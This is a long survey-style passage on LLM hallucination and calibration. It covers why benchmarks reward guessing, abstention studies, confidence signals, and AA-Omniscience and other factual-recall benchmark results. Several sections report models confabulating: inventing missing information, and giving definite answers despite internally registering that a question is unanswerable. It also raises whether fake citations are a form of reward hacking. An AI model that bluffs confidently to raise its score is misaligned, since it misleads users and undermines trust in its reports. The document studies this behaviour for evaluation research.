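
### Why guessing survives post-training

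Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage developers from doing so. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its scoring guide may rate an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains a falsehood.

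On such tests, a guess can only raise the score. For example, o4-mini scored slightly higher on SimpleQA than the more careful GPT-5-mini. Students bluff in exams for the same reason, but they also learn outside school that bluffing can be embarrassing. Models, in the paper's phrase, are always in "test-taking" mode.

People's ratings may have the same effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the automated scorers trained on those ratings learn that preference.

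The argument about tests is convincing, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that it shows only which strategy earns the most points, not how much confabulation the tests cause. Kalai and colleagues blame both inability and incentives, but their analysis does not separate the two empirically. One way to separate them is to compare questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer, because a model may be about equally ignorant in both cases but the honest reply differs.

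### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose turning the earlier abstention rule into an instruction. Each question would include the scoring and the confidence threshold that follows from it. For example, the instruction might be to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points.

They want to add this wording to tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, in which models repair software. A new test of confabulation would have little influence while the well-known ones still reward guessing. Stating the penalty also makes the comparison fairer. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher, but a model told the penalty can adjust to it.

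The choice of penalty is still somewhat arbitrary, since Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to the harm each mistake would do. The penalty is also the same for every wrong answer to a question, whether the answer is off by a day or a century.

A bigger worry is whether models can follow the instruction. On SimpleQA, the leading models of late 2025 did so only in part, abstaining too rarely at high penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) distinguishes abstaining from following the stated threshold, since a model may become more cautious after any mention of a penalty without moving its cut-off to the right place. The study therefore gives open models the same 75% threshold in different forms. One version gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a mistake, which makes 75% the break-even point without any penalty. Another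 part of the study supplies the probability that a proposed answer is right, so the model only has to apply the rule.

Developers could instead train models to follow a stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tries to do this with a single model, using the same scoring rule as the reward. An earlier attempt, which varied the threshold at random during training, failed. Its developers thought the full range of thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

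### What a model can detect

A scoring rule helps only if the model has some signal of when it is likely to be wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reported such signals. The larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. The predictions were useful but carried over only partly to new kinds of question.

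Another signal is agreement among repeated answers. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday are a clear sign of guessing. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) measures agreement by putting each question to a model several times, grouping answers that mean the same thing and taking the share in the largest group. If seven of ten answers agree, the score is 0.7.

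They then converted these scores into realistic confidence figures and trained the models to state them after a single answer. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and its discrimination rose from 0.53, close to chance, to 0.76. Accuracy barely changed. The gains were smaller in medicine, law and other subjects outside the training set. Training a model to state its confidence also did not reliably make it better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

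Using signals of this quality to decide when a model should abstain can mean losing many correct answers. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning had an average discrimination of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a discrimination of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52% of its *correct* answers. With a discrimination of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28% of them, and the share drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The exact losses depend on the simulated confidence scores, but they help explain why a company might tolerate confabulations even when its model's confidence is a decent guide to whether an answer is right.

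Researchers have also looked for such signals inside models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work on circuits that recognise names and produce confabulations when they misfire. This could happen, for instance, when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question.

Their own study looks at whether a model answers or says it doesn't know. Before writing its first word, a model scores every possible opening. The researchers subtracted the highest score for an opening such as "Don't know" from the highest score for any other opening, so a positive difference means the model leans towards answering. In ten small models, the sign of the difference matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

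The difference also contained information about whether a question had an answer, with an average discrimination of 0.811. Yet it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions. To find out why, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the models and identified the components that mattered to the decision, typically about 5% of the total. Those in the earlier layers increased the leaning towards answering, and those in later layers reduced it, often by too little. A small separate program that read these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own leaning did, so some of the information in the components was lost when the model combined them.

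The test questions either had no definite answer or came with passages that did not contain the answer. A question about an obscure chemist's birthday is different, because it has an answer but the model lacks the fact. A model might be good at spotting unanswerable questions and still be poor at noticing gaps in its own knowledge.

### What later training does to the signals

Post-training can damage these signals. The standard example is GPT-4, from 2023. In OpenAI's charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

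A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, option A has a 60% chance of being right and option B has 40%. The pretraining penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. Now replace the penalty with a reward of 1 for each right answer. If the model chooses A with probability x, its expected reward is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

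This is highest when x is 1, so the model learns to choose A every time. It then assigns a probability of 100% to an answer that is right 60% of the time.

Training models to reason at length before answering had a related effect. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, such as how much prednisone to give a dog on a dose of 5 mg/kg when the dog's weight is not stated. It compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers had built them from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, which their training had emphasised. They often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, but they still finished with a definite answer.

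The drop may come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Tülu 3, an open model, has published versions from each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved after training on example conversations and human preferences, but fell after this reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers teaches models to give them even when none exist. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

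These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 24% may not apply to current ones. Even then, giving OpenAI's o1 more effort to reason had mixed effects. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports the basic finding, since the reasoning models it tested registered internally that a problem was unsolvable but did not state this in their answers. A 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, *Metacognition in LLMs*, describes work in which long reasoning improved performance but worsened self-assessment. But Yona and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which reasoning models were better at expressing confidence. Both results could hold, since a model can give a sensible confidence figure when asked and still fail, without prompting, to point out that a question has no answer.

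### When a model is consistently wrong

Special training might improve a model's ability to recognize its own errors, even if ordinary training weakens it. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, then tested each model on topics it had not trained on. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, although part of the gain may come from reading the predictions from the models' internal activity instead of asking for them in words.

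This looks like a great success until one asks what the models had learned to predict. Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with accuracy, the probability that a model gives to the right option, and also with consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates on any one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. Three hypothetical questions with four options each, where A is always right, show how the two measures come apart:

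| | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact the model has learned | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 97% | 0.88 |
| Fact it has never seen | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Falsehood it has learned | 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.88 |

Measuring a model's consistency reveals when it is guessing blindly. But the model scores as high on a falsehood it has learned as on a fact it has learned, because the formula doesn't depend on which option is right. Asking the model again doesn't help either, since it will almost always repeat the mistake.

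The trained models had this blind spot. On medical topics outside its training, one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, made predictions that correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It greatly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of blind guessing. In arithmetic the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, so the model could learn where it tended to fail. On science or medicine questions, models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency.

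Yax and colleagues think that a model can learn from past test results which subjects it is bad at, but that those results don't help it judge its knowledge of an unfamiliar subject. There it has only its internal confidence, and a false belief from the training text can produce the same internal signal as a true one. They also cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they perceive follows the consistency of their judgments more closely than their accuracy. If that also holds for factual knowledge, people share this weakness, and a fair comparison would have to measure how often people and models are *consistently* wrong.

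The experiments used small models that answered without reasoning, so larger ones may do better. Still, the result fits the two sources of error described above. Facts missing from the training text tend to produce scattered guesses, which repeated sampling can catch, whereas popular misconceptions produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. Reinforcement learning may make guesses harder to catch by concentrating them on a single answer.

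### Wording that matches the doubt

Yona and colleagues doubt that models will ever separate all their errors from their knowledge, and they propose an easier goal called *faithful uncertainty*. A model's wording should match its internal uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. It would use "I am confident" for a stable answer and "I might be mistaken" for one that could easily have been different. This doesn't require determining whether the answer is right, so everything required is, at least in principle, already inside the model.

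If a model has 60% confidence in each answer in a group, and 60% of them are right, it can avoid errors only by withholding the whole group, including the correct majority. Under faithful uncertainty, it would give all the answers and mark them as doubtful. Yona and colleagues would not call the wrong ones hallucinations, since they reserve that word for errors made with confidence. This definition can lower the number of hallucinations without reducing errors, and a model could meet it by adding "I think" to every answer. They rule out such blanket hedging by requiring each hedge to reflect the model's doubt about that particular answer.

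The survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues reports that leading models still largely fail to express their internal doubt faithfully, though special prompts and a training reward for good self-assessment both help. The training is difficult because the right wording depends on what the model currently knows. An example that teaches it to say "I don't know" about a fact becomes wrong once it has learned that fact. A model might also pick up a superficial habit, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, without drawing on its internal doubt.

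Yona and colleagues acknowledge that users may prefer decisive answers, but respond that a model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain and leave the rest of its reply alone. They also argue that the same signal would help agents decide when to look something up and how far to trust what they find. However, a model that has firmly learned a falsehood has no internal uncertainty to express, so it would state the falsehood as plain fact and still count as faithful. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes", and the only remedy they see is to give the model more knowledge.

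## Recalling facts without looking them up

A model's factual answers can become more trustworthy because it recalls more facts, or because it declines to answer more often when it lacks them. The leading models of late 2026 do both better than those of a year earlier, but the balance between the two differs a lot between companies. AA-Omniscience is the most useful record of this because it tests recall without search and counts wrong answers separately from declined questions.

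### How AA-Omniscience works

The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of American wages and because people already use language models in them.

An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions. The aim was to write questions that only an expert in the field could answer. The agent turned facts from recent, authoritative publications into questions with a single short answer, such as a name, a date or a number, then rewrote or discarded the ones that didn't work. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a case that the Privy Council, a court in London, decided in 2020. It dropped a question about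 when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, since a good programmer has no reason to know that. The agent also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard for them.

The prompt instructs the models under test to give only the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. Kalai and colleagues would want it to also state the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. It doesn't, so the models aren't told how confident they should be before answering.

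Another language model does the grading. For a question on the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, the right answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partly correct, and "28.0" is wrong. Grading is strict about version numbers, so "1.5" is wrong if the key has "1.5.0", but it is lenient about hedges. In one example from the grading instructions, a model replies that it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. It was Ginet, and the reply counts as an abstention. A wrong guess with the same disclaimer would also go unpenalized, which makes sense if the aim is to detect falsehoods presented as fact.

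### From 4.8 to 54

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested had a net score above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. The top score then rose quickly. On their leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33 by about March 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 43 in the August version. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard just before the questions changed.

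Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed the easy questions and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and fixed some that were ambiguous or wrong. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

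The firm warns against comparing scores across the two versions, and 4.8 and 54 come from different questions. But the revision can't be the main reason for the rise, because Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the old set and 46 on the new. On the old questions alone, the top score rose from 4.8 to 44 in under a year.

The hallucination rate gives a much more confusing picture. It was 81% for GPT-5 and is about 70% for Fable 5.1, which looks like slow progress. But the rate covers only the questions that a model fails to get right, and Fable 5.1 fails far fewer of them. The share of *all* questions that a model gets wrong is

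wrong share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

GPT-5 gets 39% of questions right and about 49% wrong (its hallucination rate of 81% times the 61% it doesn't get right). Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and has a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, of 46, so it gets 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which implies that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong.

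| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original questions* | | | | | |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| *Version 1.1* | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 70% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

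(Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had one of the lowest hallucination rates of 2025. Yet it got as large a share of questions wrong as Fable 5.1 does now, and far fewer right. The last column, which shows how often a definite answer is false, is probably closest to what a user cares about. GPT-5's definite answers were false more than half the time, while about one in four of Fable 5.1's are false and about one in 14 of Gemini 4 Carbon's. The questions were chosen for their difficulty, so error rates on everyday questions should be much lower.

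Whether Gemini 4 Carbon is better than Fable 5.1 depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is k points, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22k and Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 59 − 5k, so Fable 5.1 is ahead only if k is below roughly a half. Jackson and colleagues have considered lowering the penalty from 1 to 0.5, which would leave the two almost level at 57 and 56.

### Trouble with the hallucination rate

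*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Gemini 4 Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a lower hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right. On the last leaderboard for the original questions, a model with only a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong, and a model that small can answer very few questions correctly.

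The rate can also go up when a model improves. Suppose a model fails 40 questions, answering 20 wrongly and declining 20, for a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but out of 30 failures, so its rate rises to 67%.

This matters because Artificial Analysis uses the rate in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% in the index, and one minus the hallucination rate has 5%. That partly addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint about the tests developers compete on. But if a model with Fable 5.1's results (about 660 wrong answers among 960 failures) learned the answer to one question it used to decline, it would gain 0.0033 index points for accuracy and lose 0.0036 for its hallucination rate, a tiny net penalty for learning something.

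Developers' own hallucination rates are even harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% within three hours. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. On AA-Omniscience, Astra's rate is 51% and Sol's is 92%. Both sets of figures can be right, because the rate depends heavily on which questions a tester asks and what goes in the denominator.

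### Knowing more or abstaining more

A little algebra separates the two sources of improvement. Let A be accuracy and H the hallucination rate, both as fractions, with 0 for the older model and 1 for the newer one. The change in net score, divided by 100, is the sum of

gain from knowing more = (1 + H₀)(A₁ − A₀)

gain from abstaining more = (H₀ − H₁)(1 − A₁)

Each newly known fact earns a point. It also leaves one fewer failed question, and the older model lost a point on a share H₀ of its failed questions. The gain from abstaining comes from the questions the newer model still fails, where it may now guess less often. Partly correct answers count as abstentions here, since both score zero. Crediting the two changes in the opposite order would slightly change the numbers below but not their signs.

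| Original questions | Change in net score | From knowing more | From abstaining more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1 | +38 | +46 | −8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | +17 | −2 | +19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | about +23 | +8 | about +15 |

All of the improvement in Anthropic's models came from knowing more. Fable 5.1 gets nearly twice as many questions right as Claude 4.1 Opus did, but when it doesn't get a question right, it is more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus was to have given a wrong answer. The trend is also uneven from one release to the next. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. Since the hallucination rate rose, the higher score must have come from getting more questions right.

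Google's models improved in two separate steps. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was much more accurate than earlier models, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives its hallucination rate as 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Results also improved on another test of recall without search, the "Parametric" part of Google DeepMind's FACTS factuality tests, where Google DeepMind (2025) reported 35% fewer errors for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

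Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then answered 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave wrong answers to only about 22%, compared with 40%. Such a small loss of accuracy is surprising, because in Yona and colleagues' simulation, avoiding most errors meant withholding about half of the correct answers. Either Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is much better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones than the simulated model was, or it also learned new facts that made up for the correct answers it withheld. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

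Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's and that its hallucination rate was 51%, down from Sol's 92%. The table uses an estimate that Astra answers about 63% of the questions correctly, calculated from its net score of 44 and its hallucination rate of 51%, though those two figures come from slightly different settings of the model.

OpenAI had gone the other way in April 2025. According to the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, o3 abstained on 8% of the questions in PersonQA, an in-house test about public figures, down from 37% for its predecessor, o1. o3 got more questions right than o1 (59% against 47%), but it also gave about twice as many false answers (33% against 16%). Many people took the increase in false answers as a sign that reasoning models were becoming less truthful. With AA-Omniscience's scoring,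 o3 would have had 26 points and o1 31, a modest setback. o4-mini did worse than both, with 36% right and 48% wrong.

### Questions sorted by obscurity

The best independent check on these results comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which was designed to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from how many obscure facts they know. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and put them to 201 models. Many ask when a museum, bridge or university opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field, plus a paper, system, institution or co-author to show that the model isn't guessing from the name.

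Each question's tier depended on the smallest of six reference models that could answer it. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third-smallest model could answer it and the second-smallest could not. Questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong were dropped as probably ambiguous. Li later found 89 more questions with problems, such as two researchers sharing a name, and left them out of the results.

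Among 93 open models of known size, accuracy in recalling facts rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a science test that leans on reasoning, so newer models have improved at reasoning but little, if at all, at recalling facts. Letting models reason before answering raised recall accuracy by only about 2 points on average, and it didn't help with the most obscure facts.

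If this also holds for commercial models, most of the improvement in factual recall on AA-Omniscience has come from making models bigger. That is expensive, and the improvement could slow if companies stop scaling up. How often models decline to answer depends much more on post-training, so it can rise or fall abruptly from one release to the next.

Li's results show how abrupt the changes can be. For the three most obscure tiers, Li divided the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers and refusals, which is almost the same as AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version had rates of 98–99%, while GPT-5's small versions, mini and nano, had rates of 3–4%. Claude models averaged 11%, and Google's small Gemma models ranged from 89% to 97%.

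Li calls this rate a vendor's signature, which seems too strong given how much OpenAI's rate changed within one generation. The rate also varies between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 10% on Li's questions, but its results on AA-Omniscience imply about 49%. When asking about researchers, Li explicitly invites the model to say so if it doesn't know the person, which may partly explain the difference.

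Refusals can also make a model's factual recall look worse than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's test, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. It is unlikely that Sonnet 4 had lost so much knowledge, but as Li acknowledges, its refusals don't show how many of the questions it could have answered correctly. Scores fell similarly from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, again with more refusals. Li's main score gives zero for both refusals and wrong answers, so the newer models could be more reliable despite scoring lower.

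The facts models get wrong fit the theory of one-off facts from Kalai and colleagues. Models answered 37–47% of questions about founding years incorrectly, but fewer than 1% of those about capitals. Text about a famous bridge often repeats its name but rarely mentions the year it opened, and a model can guess any plausible year. Models also recognised 44.6% of researchers with unusual names but only 22.6% of those with common East Asian names, after Li controlled for citation counts. A user asking about a person with a common name therefore has more reason to doubt the answer.

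Answer keys contain errors here too. Li audited the 557 questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found that some of its entries were wrong. For example, it listed 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia lists 2017. When Li corrected the answer key, every affected question moved from the most obscure tier to the fifth, because models had given correct answers that were marked wrong.

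### The missing human score

Neither test includes any people, so neither shows how far models are from people or even which side is ahead.

Whether AI has caught up with people on AA-Omniscience would depend on which people took the test. A tax lawyer facing questions on anatomy, Python libraries and mining would know almost none of the answers, and a sensible one would decline nearly all of them and end up with a net score slightly above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, and the leading models have surely had broader knowledge than any individual for some time. A harder comparison would give each of the 42 topics to specialists in it, with the same instruction to decline when unsure. A specialist in contract law might recall the 2020 Privy Council case at once, or might remember only that there was one. No one knows how 42 such specialists would score.

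The way the agent selected questions would distort even that comparison. Suppose two models each know 60% of the facts in a field, and their gaps are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the questions that one model misses, that model scores 0% and the other still scores 60%. The real filter was milder, and models tend to miss the same obscure facts, but it must have lowered the scores of the models from 2025 somewhat. Part of the rise from 4.8 may therefore reflect how the questions were selected rather than better recall. Gemini 3 Pro came out after the question set, so the rise from its score of 16 to GPT-6 Astra's 44 should be largely unaffected.

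People who took the test would be in the same position as the model that played no part in selecting the questions. The agent removed questions that models found easy, and version 1.1 removed more of them, but nobody removed questions that specialists found easy. The test is therefore weighted towards facts that models don't know, and specialists would do better relative to the models on it than on an unfiltered sample of facts from their field.

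## Stating how confident to be

AA-Omniscience records whether a model answers or declines, but someone deciding whether to check an answer would often rather know the probability that it is right. Early chatbots estimated this poorly. On 2,487 American medical exam questions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models stated confidence above 80% whether they were right or wrong, and GPT-3.5 typically stated 100%, according to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*.

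### Life tables as an answer key

Michael and colleagues put six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They report that the models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy 79%. Weighting each set by its number of questions lowers the averages to about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine points. The table shows averages of the 11 models' individual results.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence |
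|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | Rating a supplied answer, right about half the time | 52% | 69% |

On average, the models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, much as people are. But few individual models fit that average. On the logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% right with a stated confidence of 98%, while GPT-4o got 36% right with a stated confidence of 86%. On the reading questions, OpenAI's o3 got 98% right with a stated confidence of only 76%.

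In most of these sets, the hard questions differ from the easy ones in subject and format as well as difficulty. Each answer is also either right or wrong, so nobody can tell whether 70% was the correct confidence for that question. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to avoid both problems. In a typical question, an American man has lived to at least 25, and the task is to guess his age at death and give the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. Changing the margin to 1, 10 or 20 years makes the question harder or easier without changing anything else.

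The true probability comes from a life table, which lists the chance of dying at each age. Let qᵢ be the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The chance that a person aged a lives to age i is

Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ)(1 − qₐ₊₁) … (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

and the chance that a guess of k is within r years is the sum of Sᵢ × qᵢ over all ages from k − r to k + r. Suppose, with invented rates, that a 98-year-old has a 30% chance of dying at 98, that those who reach 99 have a 35% chance of dying at that age, and that those who reach 100 have a 40% chance. A guess of 99, give or take a year, is then right with probability

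0.3 + 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.727

A model that states 73% has the right confidence, and this can be checked without waiting for the outcome. The real table uses American death rates for 2022, so strictly speaking its probabilities apply to people who face those rates all their lives.

On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. The two groups' guesses were about equally good, with average scores of 54% and 53% when the best possible guesses would have scored 57%, so the difference was almost entirely in how well their confidence matched their chances of being right. The reasoning models' confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Taken together, the 11 models still adjusted their confidence too little for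 the margin of error allowed. With a one-year margin, their stated confidence was 34% when the true probability was 10%, and with a 20-year margin it was 81% when the true probability was 92%.

Some models may have remembered the life table. Michael and colleagues had another model search the written reasoning for specific table values. It found clear signs of them in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and in half of o3's, but almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Yet these two Claude models had ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063, better than any of the chat models, so memory can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning may not fully explain the advantage either, because several of the chat models were older or smaller.

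No people took LifeEval, so it shows a difference between kinds of model but nothing about the gap with people.

### A shared sense of difficulty

When a model is less confident on harder questions, its confidence may reflect its own abilities, or only how hard the questions are in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to distinguish the two. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve each question in six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The models answered yes or no, and attempted the questions separately.

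The main test compares two models at a time:

1. For each question, note whether one model said yes and the other no.
2. Note whether one of them got the question right and the other got it wrong.
3. Calculate how closely the differences in confidence match the differences in results, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

If models' predictions reflect their own strengths, Claude should be more likely than Gemini to answer a question about Norman law correctly when Claude predicts that it can and Gemini predicts that it can't. Across all pairs of models, the average match between differences in predictions and differences in correctness was 0.037 on general knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics.

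Models could produce even these small numbers without self-knowledge. Suppose one model is stronger than the other and both can tell only how hard a question is for models in general. Both say yes to the easy questions and get them right, and both say no to the hardest and get them wrong. On the questions in between, the stronger model tends to say yes and succeed while the weaker one says no and fails, which produces a positive match. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs of models with similar accuracy, the match disappeared on every benchmark but one, a set of competition mathematics problems.

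The exception occurred because the reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a mathematics problem, often solved it before answering. The match was clearest between a reasoning model and an ordinary one, with a median of 0.129, and was not statistically significant between two models of the same kind.

Moran and Whiting conclude that models can roughly predict what language models in general can do, but show no significant ability to predict their own particular strengths. Other results in the study fit this. In the competition mathematics set, the share of all models that said they could solve a problem was a better predictor of GPT-4o's success than GPT-4o's own answers, even when GPT-4o answered 20 times (discrimination of 0.742 against 0.630).

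However, the test could miss some self-knowledge. A model may answer yes whether it is 55% or 95% sure, and the test treats both answers as equally confident. There is also evidence that the yes-or-no answers left out some information. Moran and Whiting trained a simple program to predict success from surface features of the models' written reasoning, such as the number of times "maybe" or "wait" appeared. On three of the six benchmarks, it predicted success better than the tested model's own repeated answers did. On a broad knowledge test, for example, its discrimination was 0.706, compared with 0.632 for GPT-4o.

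Moran and Whiting's definition of self-knowledge is also strict. A model must assess its ability without using it, so solving the problem first counts as a workaround. That makes sense for a system that has to pick the best model for a question before paying for an answer. A user who only wants to know how far to trust a reply doesn't need to care whether the model worked the problem out first. The results are therefore a good argument against choosing between models by asking each whether it can do the job, but much weaker evidence that models lack self-knowledge. The study didn't test people, so it doesn't show that they would do better.

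There may be better questions to ask a model than how confident it is. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 tasks and then rate several things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, their ability and the effort the task took. For most models, effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. Using the best rating for each model improved discrimination between failures and successes by an average of 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat, but effort came out ahead too often for luck to be a likely explanation.

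Results also depend on how the tester obtains the confidence figure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the confidence a model states and the confidence computed from its probabilities do not measure the same thing. Steyvers and Peters reported that computed figures are better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But for the three models where Michael and colleagues could compare the two, the stated figures were usually slightly better *calibrated*. They acknowledge that their comparison is flawed because once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, it gives C a very high probability whether or not C is right.

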